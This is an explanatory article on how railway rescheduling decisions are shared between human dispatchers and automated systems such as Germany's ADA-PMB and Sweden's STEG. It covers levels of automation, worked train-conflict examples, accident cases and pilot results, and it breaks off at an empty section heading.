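# Dividing rescheduling decisions between train dispatchers and automated agents

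## How trains are rescheduled, and which decisions can be shared

Rescheduling trains means changing their order, times or routes, or cancelling them, while the railway is operating. It becomes necessary when trains run late, equipment fails or an incident closes a line. On most railways, these decisions are made by a dispatcher, who oversees a line or a region from a control centre. Dispatchers have traditionally relied on experience, a timetable and a telephone.

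Software can now forecast train movements, detect conflicts (two trains needing the same piece of track at the same time), and compute a solution within about a minute. Railways therefore have to decide how to divide the work between the dispatcher and the software. The software can recommend an action and leave the choice to the dispatcher, carry out a plan the dispatcher has made, or act by itself unless the dispatcher intervenes. In some designs, the division changes with the situation.

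### Who does what in a control centre

Signallers set routes and signals in a small area, such as a junction or a large station. Dispatchers decide the order, timing and routing of trains over a longer line or a region. Network controllers coordinate traffic across several dispatchers' areas, especially when a large incident spreads. All three usually work for the infrastructure manager, the company or agency that runs the tracks. The companies that run the trains have their own control staff, who find crews and vehicles for each service.

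Titles do not translate well, and in some countries one person holds two of these jobs. The best comparison comes from Schipper and Gerrits, in *Differences and similarities in European railway disruption management practices*, who watched and interviewed control-room staff in five countries in 2015 and 2016. Germany had the sharpest split. More than 12,000 signallers worked there, most of them in local signal boxes, some of which still had mechanical levers. Seven regional centres had about ten dispatchers each. A German dispatcher does not touch the signals. As Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, explain, the dispatcher usually telephones the signaller with each change, and every call adds work. (DB InfraGO is the German infrastructure manager, formerly DB Netz.)

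In the Netherlands, Schipper and Gerrits found 13 regional centres and a less clear division of work. The *treindienstleider* was mainly responsible for the safe use of the track around one node, which is a signaller's job, but also rescheduled trains within that area. One or two regional traffic controllers per centre managed the flow of trains across the region. Denmark had merged the two jobs, so that one person in a regional centre both set the routes and decided the order of trains. In Belgium the jobs were separate. Signal box staff were responsible for safe track use and carried out instructions, while the national control centre made all the rescheduling decisions.

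These differences matter for any plan to introduce an agent (software that chooses rescheduling actions). A Danish dispatcher who accepted advice could set the route at once, while a German dispatcher still had to pass it to a colleague who might know the station better and disagree.

### Disturbances and disruptions

The larger the problem, the more people have to be involved in rescheduling. *Handling uncertainty in train timetable rescheduling* (Zhan, Xie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes disturbances from disruptions. In a disturbance, a process such as a run between two stations or a stop at a platform takes longer than the timetable allows, and trains become late. Changing the timetable is normally enough to fix this. A disruption is a larger incident, such as a blocked line, that also requires the railway to reschedule crews and rolling stock.

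Usage outside the research literature is looser. The glossary of RNE, the association of European infrastructure managers, uses *disruption* for any unplanned event that requires staff to intervene in the running of trains. The same entry cites a separate statistical term, "extensive disruption", for the suspension of services on a main line for more than six hours. The research distinction is more useful here because it depends on which resources someone has to rearrange.

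For a disturbance, the dispatcher has a short list of actions:

- retiming, for example holding a train at a station for a few minutes;
- reordering, so that one train overtakes another or goes first through a junction;
- local rerouting, to another platform or a parallel track.

All of these remain available in a disruption, but they are rarely enough. Staff may also cancel trains, turn them back before the blockage (short-turning), send them over a different line or put passengers on buses. On railways with seat reservations, they may move passengers to other trains. Each cancellation leaves a vehicle, and often a crew, in the wrong place for the next service. According to TU Delft course material, the effect is often still noticeable the next day.

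Zhan and colleagues point out that people usually don't know how long a disruption will last when it starts, yet many of the algorithms they review take the duration as given. A repair may take forty minutes or four hours, and a plan that suits the shorter repair may be a poor one for the longer.

Who decides on the new plan also differs between countries. In the Dutch system that Schipper and Gerrits observed, the main train company, NS, decided on the alternative service within limits set by the infrastructure manager, ProRail. NS and ProRail had prepared contingency plans for almost every kind of blockage on every line, but staff still had to check each plan against the situation, and a small deviation could make it unworkable. Denmark had only about 30 such plans. Staff of the infrastructure manager and the main train company met in one room to work out solutions on the spot, and nobody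 recorded most of these solutions for later use. German regional centres made most decisions themselves, in consultation with the train companies, and often sent long-distance trains round a blockage on routes that were not in any plan.

The boundary between the two cases is not always clear to staff. Dutch staff were sometimes unsure when a local problem had become one for the national centre, and staff in Germany relied partly on intuition to decide when to step in. A railway that wants an agent to handle small problems and people to handle large ones would have to define the boundary more exactly than either country had.

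### What the interlocking guarantees

A rescheduling decision, whether made by a dispatcher or an automated agent, takes effect on the track through the interlocking, the safety equipment that blocks any route that would conflict with one already set. When a signaller, or software acting for the signaller, requests a route, the interlocking also checks that the points are in the correct position. In normal working on modern lines, the signal stays at stop while the section ahead shows as occupied. One common detector is the axle counter, which counts the axles entering and leaving a section.

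A poor rescheduling decision therefore normally causes delay rather than a collision. If a dispatcher or an agent sends a slow freight train ahead of an express, the express loses time behind it. If two trains meet on a single-track line with nowhere to pass, both stand still until one of them reverses. Railways can consider giving these decisions to software in large part because the interlocking checks the resulting route, whether a person or a program requested it.

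The protection has gaps, mostly when equipment fails. Railway Gazette, commenting on the 2016 collision at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, observed that technical systems need an override so that traffic can continue after a fault. When part of the equipment is out of use, which railways call degraded working, people take over checks that the equipment normally performs. A driver may then pass a signal at stop, or enter a section, on the signaller's instruction.

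A 2022 collision in Germany shows how fallback working can go wrong when automatic train control fails. On 17 November, a freight train near Meinersen lost its connection to the control system and stopped, as designed. The signaller then had to verify that the line ahead was clear before telling the driver to continue. She missed two other freight trains standing in the section. The train continued above the permitted speed and ran into the back of one of them, causing minor injuries to the driver and about 4 million euros in damage. In *Train collision Meinersen station* (2025), the Federal Authority for Railway Accident Investigation considers it possible that she checked only the part of the section shown on one monitor, which was clear, and not the part beyond its edge. It describes this kind of fallback working as operation "temporarily with a reduced safety level".

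The earlier collision, on 19 May near Altheim in Hesse, killed a driver. According to the same authority's *Train collision Altheim (Hesse) halt* (2023), it began when a signaller cancelled a route at Babenhausen and the train-number system wrongly overwrote the number of a train already out on the line. That train travelled on without a number. The signaller at Dieburg (the English translation calls him a dispatcher) saw an occupied section with no train number in it and assumed an axle-counter fault. The rules let him reset the counter once he had watched the same train enter and leave the section, but he watched the wrong train. The driver of the train standing in the section radioed his correct position several times, but the signaller trusted the number display. He reset the counter, the section showed free, and half an hour later a third train entered on a proceed signal and struck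 the stationary one.

Neither accident resulted from a bad choice about which train should go first. An agent that only chooses the order, and whose every request passes through a working interlocking, could not have caused them in that way. But the Altheim case shows a less direct risk. A person used the number display, which was not safety-grade equipment, to justify an action that removed the protection. Traffic management systems, the software that forecasts train movements and shows conflicts, also give control room staff information that is not safety-grade, and staff may rely on it when the safety equipment seems faulty.

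### A worked example with two trains

In this invented conflict, a slow train, S, stands at a station, ready to leave on time at 10:00. It needs 12 minutes to reach the next place where one train can pass another. A fast train, F, was also due to come through at 10:00 but will arrive at 10:03. F needs 7 minutes for the same stretch. The trains must stay at least 2 minutes apart. F carries 600 passengers and S carries 200.

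The example measures each train's delay from the time it would have arrived if it had left at 10:00 with no other train on the line, which is 10:12 for S and 10:07 for F. A real timetable would have spaced the trains out, but the simplification keeps the arithmetic short.

If S goes first, it arrives at 10:12, and F, stuck behind it, arrives at 10:14 at the earliest. If F goes first, it arrives at 10:10, and S can then leave at 10:05 and arrive at 10:17.

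| | S first | F first |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of S | 0 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Delay of F | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total train delay | 7 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Passenger-minutes of delay | 4,200 | 2,800 |

Total delay is one minute lower if S goes first, but passenger-minutes, the delay of each train multiplied by the number of people aboard, are much lower if F does. Both calculations are correct; they give different weights, *w*(F) and *w*(S), to a minute of each train's delay. The weighted delay is 7*w*(F) if S goes first and 3*w*(F) + 5*w*(S) if F does, so F should go first whenever *w*(F) is more than 1.25 times *w*(S). If the weights are passenger numbers and S carries 200 people, F should go first when it carries more than 250.

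The better choice also depends on the forecast, and here an error of two minutes in one predicted arrival is enough to change it. If F arrives at 10:05 instead of 10:03, holding S for it makes F 5 minutes late and S 7, a total of 4,400 passenger-minutes. Sending S first still gives a total of 4,200, because F would have had to wait behind S even if it had arrived at 10:03.

Somebody has to set the weights, and railways have done so differently. German dispatching rules, as Schipper and Gerrits describe them, put fast trains before slow ones, so F would go first. Train companies can also buy a priority status. The rules are meant to treat all companies alike, but a late express can push a punctual local train off its schedule. Dutch practice gave trains running on time priority over late ones, so S would go first. Belgian rules also favoured fast trains, but staff could depart from the rules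 to restore service sooner. None of these rules, as described, depends on how many passengers are on the two trains.

Zieger and Richta illustrate DB InfraGO's dispatching assistant with a very similar case, in which an on-time train is in the way of a faster one that is 3 minutes late. The assistant recommends that the faster train overtake.

### The steps of a decision and the levels of automation

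Choosing between S and F is the third of four steps. First, a person or an automated system must detect that the two trains will need the same track. The second step is to identify the options, which here are the two orders, though a real station might offer another, such as using a different track. After the choice is made, someone has to carry it out by holding S, setting the route for F and telling the people concerned.

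A machine can take over any of these steps to a greater or lesser degree. The usual scale for that degree goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. It has ten levels. In the form in which later writers usually give them, they are:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
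3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts and then always informs the human.
8. It acts and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the human only if it is programmed to judge this necessary.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the human.

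In the invented example, the dispatcher at level 4 would see "F first" on the screen and would still have to make all the arrangements. At level 5, the dispatcher could make them with one click. At level 6, the software would hold S at 10:00 unless the dispatcher objected in, say, the preceding half-minute. At level 7, the dispatcher would learn of the decision once S was already waiting. An agent is autonomous when it carries out its choices without approval, so autonomy begins at level 6 on this scale.

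A single level of automation, however, describes a whole control room only crudely, because different steps can be automated to different levels. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore applied the levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. Detecting a conflict belongs to the first two, while generating options and choosing among them both belong to the third. They also argued that automation changes what people do rather than simply reducing their work.

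The national systems support the need for separate levels. Schipper and Gerrits found that software on Austria's main lines detected conflicts, proposed solutions and set routes automatically. In the Netherlands, computers set the routes, but regional traffic controllers relied on experience to notice and resolve conflicts. In Germany, Zieger and Richta report, software could already identify conflicts, but dispatchers relied on experience to resolve them. In the case of S and F, a Dutch controller would have had to spot the conflict unaided but could then have left the route setting to the computer. A German dispatcher would have seen a warning on the screen but would still have had to work out a solution and make the telephone call.

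## The system recommends and the dispatcher decides

The most cautious way to use rescheduling software is to let it calculate options and leave every decision to the dispatcher. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this covers levels 2 to 5, from a full list of options to a single suggestion that takes effect once the dispatcher approves it. If the dispatcher doesn't respond, the trains keep to the existing plan.

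One argument for this arrangement is that dispatchers know things that are missing from the data. Zieger and Richta list four kinds of dispatching conflict, and DB InfraGO's assistant, ADA-PMB, covers three of them: two trains needing the same track, a train that has left its schedule, and a train whose planned track is closed. It omits the fourth, in which two services depend on the same vehicle or crew, partly because the data are unavailable. A dispatcher who has just heard that the driver of one late train must take over another can allow for it. Signallers have local knowledge too, and Zieger and Richta expect telephone calls to continue where that knowledge gives them reason to question a recommendation.

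Software also needs a stated aim, and a railway has several. *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (Richta and Deutsch, 2024) describes two assistants with different aims, both developed by Deutsche Bahn, the group that owns DB InfraGO. ADA-PMB advises the infrastructure manager's dispatchers and aims at punctuality across the network. KI Dispo advises the control staff of train companies and aims at punctuality for passengers. In a case like that of trains S and F, the two could recommend opposite orders. A person can weigh one aim against the other and consider things that neither program was written to include, such as the last bus of the evening from the next station.

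The arrangement also keeps an identifiable person accountable. According to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*, the dispatcher or service controller is still responsible for the final decision and the safety check.

Richta and Deutsch argue that, as traffic grows, control staff can no longer track every train and work out the effect of every decision. In their design for KI Dispo, the software generates and evaluates recommendations, and the dispatcher keeps full authority to act. That authority is useful only if dispatchers have time to read the recommendations and do not approve them out of habit. Dispatchers also need experience to use it well, and Richta and Deutsch expect the railway to lose experience through demographic change and a shortage of skilled staff. New dispatchers have less local knowledge to check a recommendation against.

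### How ADA-PMB produces a recommendation

At the start of each run, ADA-PMB reads in the track layout down to individual signals and stopping points, any closures, the timetable, each train's latest reported position and the routes already set. It then selects one area and a limited period. The next 20 minutes are often enough, because too much changes after that for a longer plan to hold. Single-track lines with widely spaced passing places may need a longer period.

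The program next works out which routes each train could take and how fast it could run. A train that has to stop at a signal loses time braking and accelerating, so the model needs more than one speed profile per train. The profiles must allow the train to stop at every main signal, then start again and reach full speed. In Zieger and Richta's small example, these possibilities alone give ten profiles for one train between two signals.

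The program uses this to build a mathematical optimisation problem. It has to choose a path and a speed profile for each train, and an order of trains for each section of track. These choices must respect running times, scheduled stops and the technical rules for safe operation. Among the plans that meet these requirements, the program looks for the one with the least total delay at customer stops, taking each train's priority into account.

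DB InfraGO gives the solver, a commercial product from Gurobi, 60 seconds. For suburban railways the target is under 30 seconds, according to slides Richta (2025) presented that September. To save time, the program gives the solver non-binding hints about where a good solution may lie. Some hints come from the previous run, since traffic changes little between runs. For trains to which the old solution no longer applies, a machine-learning model predicts a speed profile from recorded situations and their solutions. Richta puts the resulting performance gain at up to about 10 per cent. DB InfraGO also tested a model that predicts whether two trains should swap places, but it brought no significant gain and is not in use.

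The solver may not find the best possible plan in 60 seconds, but it can prove how far its own plan could be from the best one. It does this by calculating a lower bound, which is a delay that no plan can go below. Suppose the best plan found so far has 100 minutes of weighted delay and the lower bound is 92. The gap is then 8 per cent, and the best possible plan has between 92 and 100 minutes of weighted delay. ADA-PMB uses a result only if the gap is no more than 10 per cent.

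Trains keep moving while the solver runs, so the last step compares the finished plan with their current positions, follows it as closely as is still possible and turns it into advice. The advice may be to let one train overtake another, change which train goes first where lines meet, or use a different track or line. Each recommendation shows the trains involved, the place and the time left to act.

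The 60-second limit also restricts the size of the area. As an example target, Zieger and Richta suggest that 90 per cent of peak-time runs should reach the 10 per cent gap, which is harder with a larger area. DB InfraGO therefore divides the network into areas, each with its own instance of the program, which passes its results to neighbouring instances. Without that exchange, an instance could hold a train for two oncoming trains in the wrong order, because it would not have the neighbouring area's plan to swap them. The exchange does not guarantee the best plan for the whole network, and the plans may take several runs to settle because the instances are not synchronised.

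### Why DB InfraGO chose optimisation

Zieger and Richta accept that machine learning may find good solutions, but object that people can hardly explain why a trained model chose one or prove that no better one exists. They therefore consider such a model unsuitable for an infrastructure manager, which has to treat competing train companies equally. They add that pure machine-learning methods usually struggle where suburban, long-distance and freight trains share the track. KI Dispo, by contrast, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in a simulation. Neutrality between competitors matters less when a company rearranges its own trains.

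ADA-PMB considers all the trains in the area together instead of using simpler rules that resolve conflicts between two trains at a time. With those rules, solving one conflict may create another, and there is no good measure of how far the final result is from the best one. According to Richta (2023), in *Automatische Dispositionsassistenz auf Grundlage Produktionsmodell Betrieb ADA-PMB für mehr Pünktlichkeit*, ADA-PMB reaches better solutions than the two-train method because it considers all the trains together.

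However, a proven gap of 8 per cent applies only to the model. The result on the track may be much worse if a forecast is wrong or the plan conflicts with a crew's next duty. The proof also does not explain the advice to a dispatcher. It may be worth holding a train because of a third train that arrives fifteen minutes later, but the dispatcher cannot tell that from the size of the gap. DB InfraGO plans to show the effects of each change beside the recommendation, which would help more.

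### The pilots and the telephone

Zieger and Richta list six active instances without naming the places. Their train counts match pilots that Richta's 2025 slides describe by name:

| Pilot area | Start | Train journeys per day | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin suburban railway | October 2020 | 1,800 | Urban only |
| Frankfurt–Hanau | November 2022 | 500 | Mixed, with freight |
| Stuttgart–Plochingen | April 2023 | 950 | Mixed, with freight |
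| Frankfurt–Riedstadt-Goddelau | Mid-2023 | 2,200 | Mixed, with freight |
| Munich suburban railway, central section | October 2023 | 900 | Urban only |
| Munich suburban railway, two branches | February 2024 | 500 | Mixed, with freight |

The Berlin count includes a May 2024 extension. Berlin was the easier place to start because its trains all run at similar speeds. The Berlin pilot had ended by September 2025, and by then DB InfraGO had added three more: Löhne–Bad Bentheim in the north-west, Munich–Lindau, and the Kinzig valley line east of Frankfurt.

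In the pilots, the recommendations appear in a separate window beside the main control system. To use one, a dispatcher has to read it, find the same trains in the control system, judge whether the advice makes sense and telephone the signaller. Zieger and Richta report that recommendations go unused as a result, especially in stressful situations with many conflicts. This is a serious weakness, since DB InfraGO intended the assistant to help in those situations. A better algorithm would not fix it, because more conflicts produce more recommendations and each needs its own call.

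In the case of S and F, the dispatcher may have only two minutes to act. Suppose the program takes its snapshot at 9:57, three minutes before S is due to leave. The solver may need until 9:58. If F has a high enough priority, the window then shows that F should go first. If the dispatcher cannot reach the signaller by 10:00, S leaves on time and F gets stuck behind it.

A dispatcher may also have good reason to refuse the same advice. Suppose F's driver has reported a door fault that will delay the train by two more minutes, and the position data do not yet show it. F will now arrive at 10:05, which makes sending S first slightly better for passengers, so the dispatcher can simply let S go.

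DB InfraGO plans to solve this by building the advice into the control system. A warning symbol will mark the conflict on the dispatcher's screen. Clicking on it will bring up the recommendation, which the dispatcher can accept or reject. If the dispatcher accepts, the recommendation moves to the signaller's screen, where the signaller can also accept or reject it. The two need to speak only if they disagree. For S and F, a few clicks would replace a telephone call.

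According to Richta's 2025 slides, recommendations will also go straight to the signaller where no dispatcher is monitoring a stretch of line. Signallers on parts of the Munich–Lindau line already use ADA-PMB without a dispatcher, and their use of it grew during summer 2025. This extends the assistant to places that had no dispatching support, but it removes one of the two human checks. The signaller who makes the remaining check knows the station well but oversees only a small area, and the reason for the recommendation may lie far outside it.

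Under the published schedule, this remedy will still be pending in late 2026. DB InfraGO is to complete the on-screen integration by the end of 2027. Zieger and Richta had said that the integration depended on a new control system, PRISMA, going live first. Trackopedia describes ADA-PMB as in use in four regions: the Frankfurt area, Munich–Lindau, Stuttgart–Plochingen and lines in North Rhine-Westphalia. DB InfraGO plans to add regions in 2027. A roadmap it presented in May 2026 lists the start of a gradual rollout of "AI-based dispatching", without naming ADA-PMB, and counts its benefits from 2027.

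DB InfraGO's plans for more automation are at an earlier stage. A system called CTMS is meant to plan train movements and carry them out, at least partly automatically, according to the German government's answers to a parliamentary inquiry (Bundestag, *Aktueller Stand der Umsetzung des europäischen Systems für das Management*, 2026). In June 2026 it was a prototype that could reschedule trains in simulated disruptions.

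### How often dispatchers follow the advice

The only substantial figure from live service comes from Frankfurt, where staff who manage bottlenecks examined recommendations about which train should go first where lines merge. According to Richta's 2025 slides, trains ran in the recommended order 7,183 times (70 per cent) and in a different order 3,048 times. Punctuality was 100 seconds better on average when trains ran in the recommended order. The effect was largest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station and on the north side of Hanau.

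The 70 per cent figure counts how often trains ran in the recommended order, and a dispatcher could have chosen that order without looking at the window. The control system has no accept button, so DB InfraGO has no direct record of why a train went first. The window's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect anonymous opinions about the advice but do not record what the dispatcher did. The share of recommendations that changed a decision could be much lower than 70 per cent.

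The 100-second figure should be interpreted with similar care. Dispatchers may depart from the advice mainly when something has gone wrong that the model has no data on, and trains would then lose time whatever the order. Neither set of slides describes a correction for this. A fair test would switch the recommendations on and off at random for comparable conflicts, or at least compare cases of similar difficulty.

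The figures also predate the 2025 slides, since Richta and Deutsch presented the same 70 per cent and 100 seconds in March 2024, along with "mainly positive feedback" from dispatchers. The figures do not separate quiet periods from busy ones, so they do not show how far use falls when conflicts increase. The planned buttons would make this easy to measure, because the control system could record every acceptance and refusal with the time and the number of open conflicts.

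### One recommendation or several

ADA-PMB gives one solution for each conflict because each recommendation is part of a single plan for the whole area. This also shortens reading time, which matters when a dispatcher has two minutes. The plan is free of further conflicts only if staff carry out all of it, so a dispatcher who rejects one part may make another unworkable. The next run can repair the plan, but it can also repeat the rejected advice, because its inputs are the track, the timetable and the trains, not the dispatcher's reasons.

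A list of alternatives gives dispatchers more room to apply their own judgement. *Real Time Intelligence* (2026), a collection of posters from the European research project FP1 MOTIONAL, describes several prototypes that offer such lists. The Spanish supplier ENYSE developed one, particularly for depots and terminal stations, using data from ADIF, Spain's infrastructure manager. Conventional algorithms forecast the conflicts. A large language model called the Solver then proposes solutions, and a second, called the Critic, challenges them. The system can return one or more solutions within a minute, listing those that cause the least delay first. A network controller must validate the choice before it takes effect.

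Using a second model to check the first may remove some bad proposals, but it gives a weaker guarantee than ADA-PMB does. A poor plan can pass the second model's check, and passing sets no limit on how much better another plan might be. The system therefore relies more on the controller to catch poor plans. ENYSE gives no figures for how often the Critic finds a fault or how often controllers reject the remaining proposals, and in May 2026 it was still testing the system for depots and terminal stations.

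Two other prototypes from the same project give the dispatcher a list of solutions. In the manual mode of a system from ÖBB, the Austrian railway, the dispatcher switches between solutions, sees each one's actions on a map, and then selects and confirms one. The prototype from the Italian supplier Mermec ranks complete plans by cost and lets the operator choose between strategies for finding them. If the software ranks everything by delay, the plan that saves the most connections may not appear, even on a longer list. Changing the strategy can bring up different plans.

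Large disruptions strengthen the case for offering alternatives, because staff have more aims to balance and usually more time to do it. Avanti West Coast, which runs long-distance trains in Britain, began a one-year trial of a timetable tool in 2026. According to Global Railway Review, staff enter a line closure, speed restriction or other incident, and the tool returns alternative timetables that they can put into operation. The trial covers the routes between England and Scotland and to North Wales. Avanti will also examine whether the tool could help to reassign crews and vehicles, which ADA-PMB leaves out.

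The Centre for Modelling and Simulation, a British research organisation, built the tool. It stores each scenario for reuse, which will give Avanti a library of prepared responses over time. As with the Dutch contingency plans, staff will have to check a stored timetable against the day's conditions or run the calculation again. Neither Avanti nor the developers of the three prototypes have published acceptance rates, or a trial in which dispatchers used both a single recommendation and a list.

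For S and F, a list could contain only the two orders, so its value would lie in the figures beside them. S first would rank higher on total train delay, with 7 minutes against 8, while F first would rank higher on passenger-minutes, with 1,400 fewer. A dispatcher who saw both figures would know that letting F overtake adds one minute of train delay but saves passengers a lot of time. The dispatcher would not learn this from an instruction to let F overtake.

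## The dispatcher plans and the machine carries out the plan

A German dispatcher who accepts a recommendation still has to telephone it to a signaller. Swedish dispatchers, whom most English-language papers call traffic controllers, operate the signals themselves from a control centre, so research there started from a different problem. In 1996, on the initiative of the national rail administration, Uppsala University began to study what made the work difficult, according to *Designing a Graphical User Interface for Train Traffic Control* (Wikström, Kauppi and colleagues, 2006). The research led to a method called control by re-planning, in which the dispatcher keeps a plan of the coming traffic up to date on a screen and automation sets the routes in that plan.

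Dispatchers worked with a paper timetable graph and a separate system for signals and points. The researchers found that dispatchers had to gather information from many separate systems and keep the overall picture in their heads. Wikström, Kauppi and colleagues (2004) write in *Train Traffic Control By Re-planning In Real-time* that this took attention away from solving traffic problems. According to Joborn and Hammarberg's slides *STEG+CATO*, from around 2012, it was still hard to know where a train was, foresee its movements and control when it arrived.

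Dispatchers therefore tended to deal with problems as they occurred. An Uppsala dissertation, *Future Train Traffic Control*, calls this "control by exception". Sandblad, Andersson and colleagues write in *STRATEG, A New Concept for Future Train Traffic Control* that in control by re-planning, the dispatcher's main task is to make sure a valid plan always exists.

### Reading and editing the graph

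The plan is a time-distance graph. *Summary and safety recommendations* (2017), from the Swedish accident investigation authority (SHK), describes the paper version. Time runs along the horizontal axis, the stations and the track between them lie along the vertical axis, and each train is a line. A steeper line means a faster train, and a horizontal line means a train standing still. The lines of trains travelling in opposite directions slope in opposite directions. On single track, these lines may cross only where one train can wait on a second track.

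The Uppsala group and the rail administration put this graph on a screen in a system called STEG, a Swedish abbreviation for controlling train traffic with an electronic graph. Suppose it shows S and F from the earlier example. S's line starts at 10:00 and reaches the next passing place at 10:12. F's line starts at 10:03 and would reach it at 10:10. The lines cross just after 10:07, about 60 per cent of the way along, where neither train can pass the other.

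To let F go first, the dispatcher drags the start of S's line to 10:05. STEG then calculates the consequences for all the trains in the displayed area and period (Sandblad, Andersson and colleagues, 2010, *Development And Implementation Of New Principles And Systems For Train Traffic Control*). S now arrives at 10:17. If the line is single track and a third train was due to enter the same stretch from the other end at 10:13, the graph shows a new conflict. That train has to wait four minutes. If it carries 200 passengers, the wait adds 800 passenger-minutes of delay, so letting F overtake saves 600 passenger-minutes instead of 1,400. The dispatcher can see this before anything happens on the track, and can keep the change or try another.

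Once the dispatcher is satisfied with the plan, they have nothing more to do. At the planned times, the automation requests the route for F and then the route for S. The interlocking checks both requests as usual. STEG holds the plan, while a separate system controls and monitors the equipment. In the northern control centre at Boden, that system is called Argus, according to Hogberg (2022) of the accident investigation authority.

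### Executing a plan and changing it

The Uppsala group objects to automation that makes its own decisions because the dispatcher can no longer predict what will happen. Anyone who can read the graph knows what automation will do next if it executes the plan, but automation that changes the plan follows rules or calculations that the graph does not show. For example, automatic route setting in Britain can apply its own rules when trains are late, so a dispatcher who holds S for F must also work out whether the software is about to send S anyway.

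*The GMOC Model*, a doctoral thesis on the theory behind STEG's design, states the requirement more generally. Operators need clear goals and a mental model of the process, and the system must let them observe the state of the process and influence it (GMOC stands for goals, models, observability and controllability). The thesis found that operators consider automation transparent and most helpful when it provides enough observability and controllability. It also argues that displays should show the full complexity of a process, because hiding it would leave operators with a poorer mental model.

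This position supports automating how decisions are carried out but leaves the decisions themselves to the dispatcher. The dispatcher and the machine share the work of detecting conflicts, because STEG helps the dispatcher identify them.

Control by re-planning prevents the machine from making surprising decisions, but an outdated plan stays in force until a person corrects it. Suppose F breaks down at 10:02, after the dispatcher has given it priority. Automation that only executes the plan keeps S waiting for F until the dispatcher notices and moves the lines. A system with its own rules could release S at once.

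### The trials

In the first large test, Kauppi, Wikström and colleagues (2006) had 21 dispatchers work with a prototype in a simulator, as reported in *Future train traffic control: control by re-planning*. Most of the dispatchers were positive about the new concepts. The researchers cautioned that train traffic was too complex for a simulation to settle every question, and that some questions required a trial in live operation.

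That trial began in April 2008 at the control centre in Norrköping, on part of the main line from Stockholm to southern Sweden with both single and double track. According to Uppsala University's *STEG* page, the team evaluated the system in May, changed it, began a second test period in September and evaluated the system again in November and December. Dispatchers kept diaries, answered questionnaires and gave interviews, while the researchers observed them, filmed them and logged their control tasks. The centre continued to use STEG after the test.

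According to the Uppsala dissertation, dispatchers at Norrköping were satisfied and felt they had taken an active part in the design and introduction. A second centre later got MULTI-STEG, a version for several simultaneous users. It let dispatchers see each other's intentions, which previously might have existed only in each person's mind. Mistakes in introducing the system caused some complications there, but attitudes were positive overall. The dissertation concludes that both versions can reduce unnecessary mental load.

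These results are good evidence that dispatchers can work this way on a real main line and that they like it, but weaker evidence that trains run better. Isaksson-Lutteman, Kauppi and colleagues (2009), in *Operative tests of a new system for train traffic control*, list safety, timeliness and energy consumption among the aims of traffic control, and user satisfaction does not show that STEG improves any of these. The people judging STEG had helped to shape it, and the university and the rail administration that developed it also ran the evaluation. Comparing delays on similar days with and without STEG would give stronger evidence of its effect on train traffic.

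### What Sweden uses today

By about 2012, STEG was in live use at Boden. Joborn and Hammarberg described it as a prototype for NTL, a national traffic control system that was to replace three types of control system. The rail administration, by then called Trafikverket, planned to give NTL functions equivalent to STEG's and introduce it across the country between 2016 and 2018. In 2017, SHK still described the paper graph as the basis of a dispatcher's work and Boden as the place where STEG had replaced it.

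STEG is still in use, however. Trafikverket's *Godspilot C-DAS Kaunis Iron*, a report on a pilot with freight trains, defines *Digital graf* (digital graph) as the ability to plan operations digitally and names STEG as the system that supports it. Trafikverket gives the same definition in its report on another pilot. It is less clear how many Swedish control centres now work with the digital graph.

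Both pilots concern the next step, getting trains to follow the plan. A connected driver advisory system (C-DAS) sends the driver speed advice based on the current plan. Sandblad, Andersson and Tschirner call the wider concept centrally guided train operation and present it as a closed control loop in which the dispatcher updates the plan, the driver follows it, and the train's reported position shows whether the plan is still achievable.

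### The RTTP Updater

Speed advice requires a more exact plan than a dispatcher can easily draw. Joborn and Hammarberg give an example of two trains meeting on single track. If the second train reaches the meeting station 25 seconds after the first, the two lose 250 seconds in total. If the second train slows down on the way and arrives 35 seconds after the first, they lose 160. The later arrival saves 90 seconds because a train that comes too early has to brake for a stop signal and then accelerate again.

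The advice fails when the other train does not arrive as planned. Trafikverket calls a train without C-DAS a "grey train". Dispatchers can follow it on the graph through the track equipment, but its driver has no connection to the plan. In earlier trials, grey trains caused trains with C-DAS to make unexpected stops. To prevent this by hand, a dispatcher would have to correct the times of every meeting whenever a grey train gained or lost a few seconds.

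The RTTP Updater takes over this fine adjustment. The Swedish research institute RISE and Trafikverket presented it in May 2026 among the FP1 MOTIONAL posters. RTTP stands for real-time traffic plan, the continually updated plan of which train uses which track and when. A deep-learning model first estimates how long each train will take to reach the next meeting point. An optimisation program then adjusts the plan for meetings on single track, and the traffic management system shows the result to the dispatcher as a proposal.

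A dispatcher used the tool in real time on the line between Alvesta and Kalmar in southern Sweden, in a demonstration covering Öresundståg passenger trains on the section from Växjö through Åryd to Hovmantorp. The developers report that the running-time estimates were better than the dispatcher had expected, that trains following the proposed plan ran more smoothly, as intended, and that the tool relieved the dispatcher of "tiresome minor updates". A demonstration on one short section can show that the proposals arrive in time and make sense to the dispatcher, but it gives little evidence of how the tool would perform on a day when most trains are late.

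The developers also say that handling proposals "can be automated". As tested, the tool fits the Uppsala principle, because the plan changes only when the dispatcher agrees. If the system accepted its own proposals, it would be changing the plan as well as executing it, which the principle was meant to exclude.

The case for allowing it anyway is that these changes are small and appear on the graph before they take effect, so the dispatcher can see the plan and, if the design permits, override it. Moving a meeting by ten seconds doesn't change which train waits or where, which are the dispatcher's real decisions. Any automation that executes a plan already has to choose the second at which it requests a route, so a very small retiming is close to execution.

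If one train keeps losing time, though, ten-second adjustments may add up until the trains should meet at a different station. A program that then moved the meeting would be making a dispatcher's decision, based on a running-time estimate that the dispatcher cannot easily check. Automatic acceptance would therefore fit the purpose of the original principle only within fixed limits. The software could move times by up to a set amount from those in the last plan the dispatcher approved, but the dispatcher would still have to approve changes to the order of trains, the track or the meeting place.

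### More conflicts than one person can re-plan

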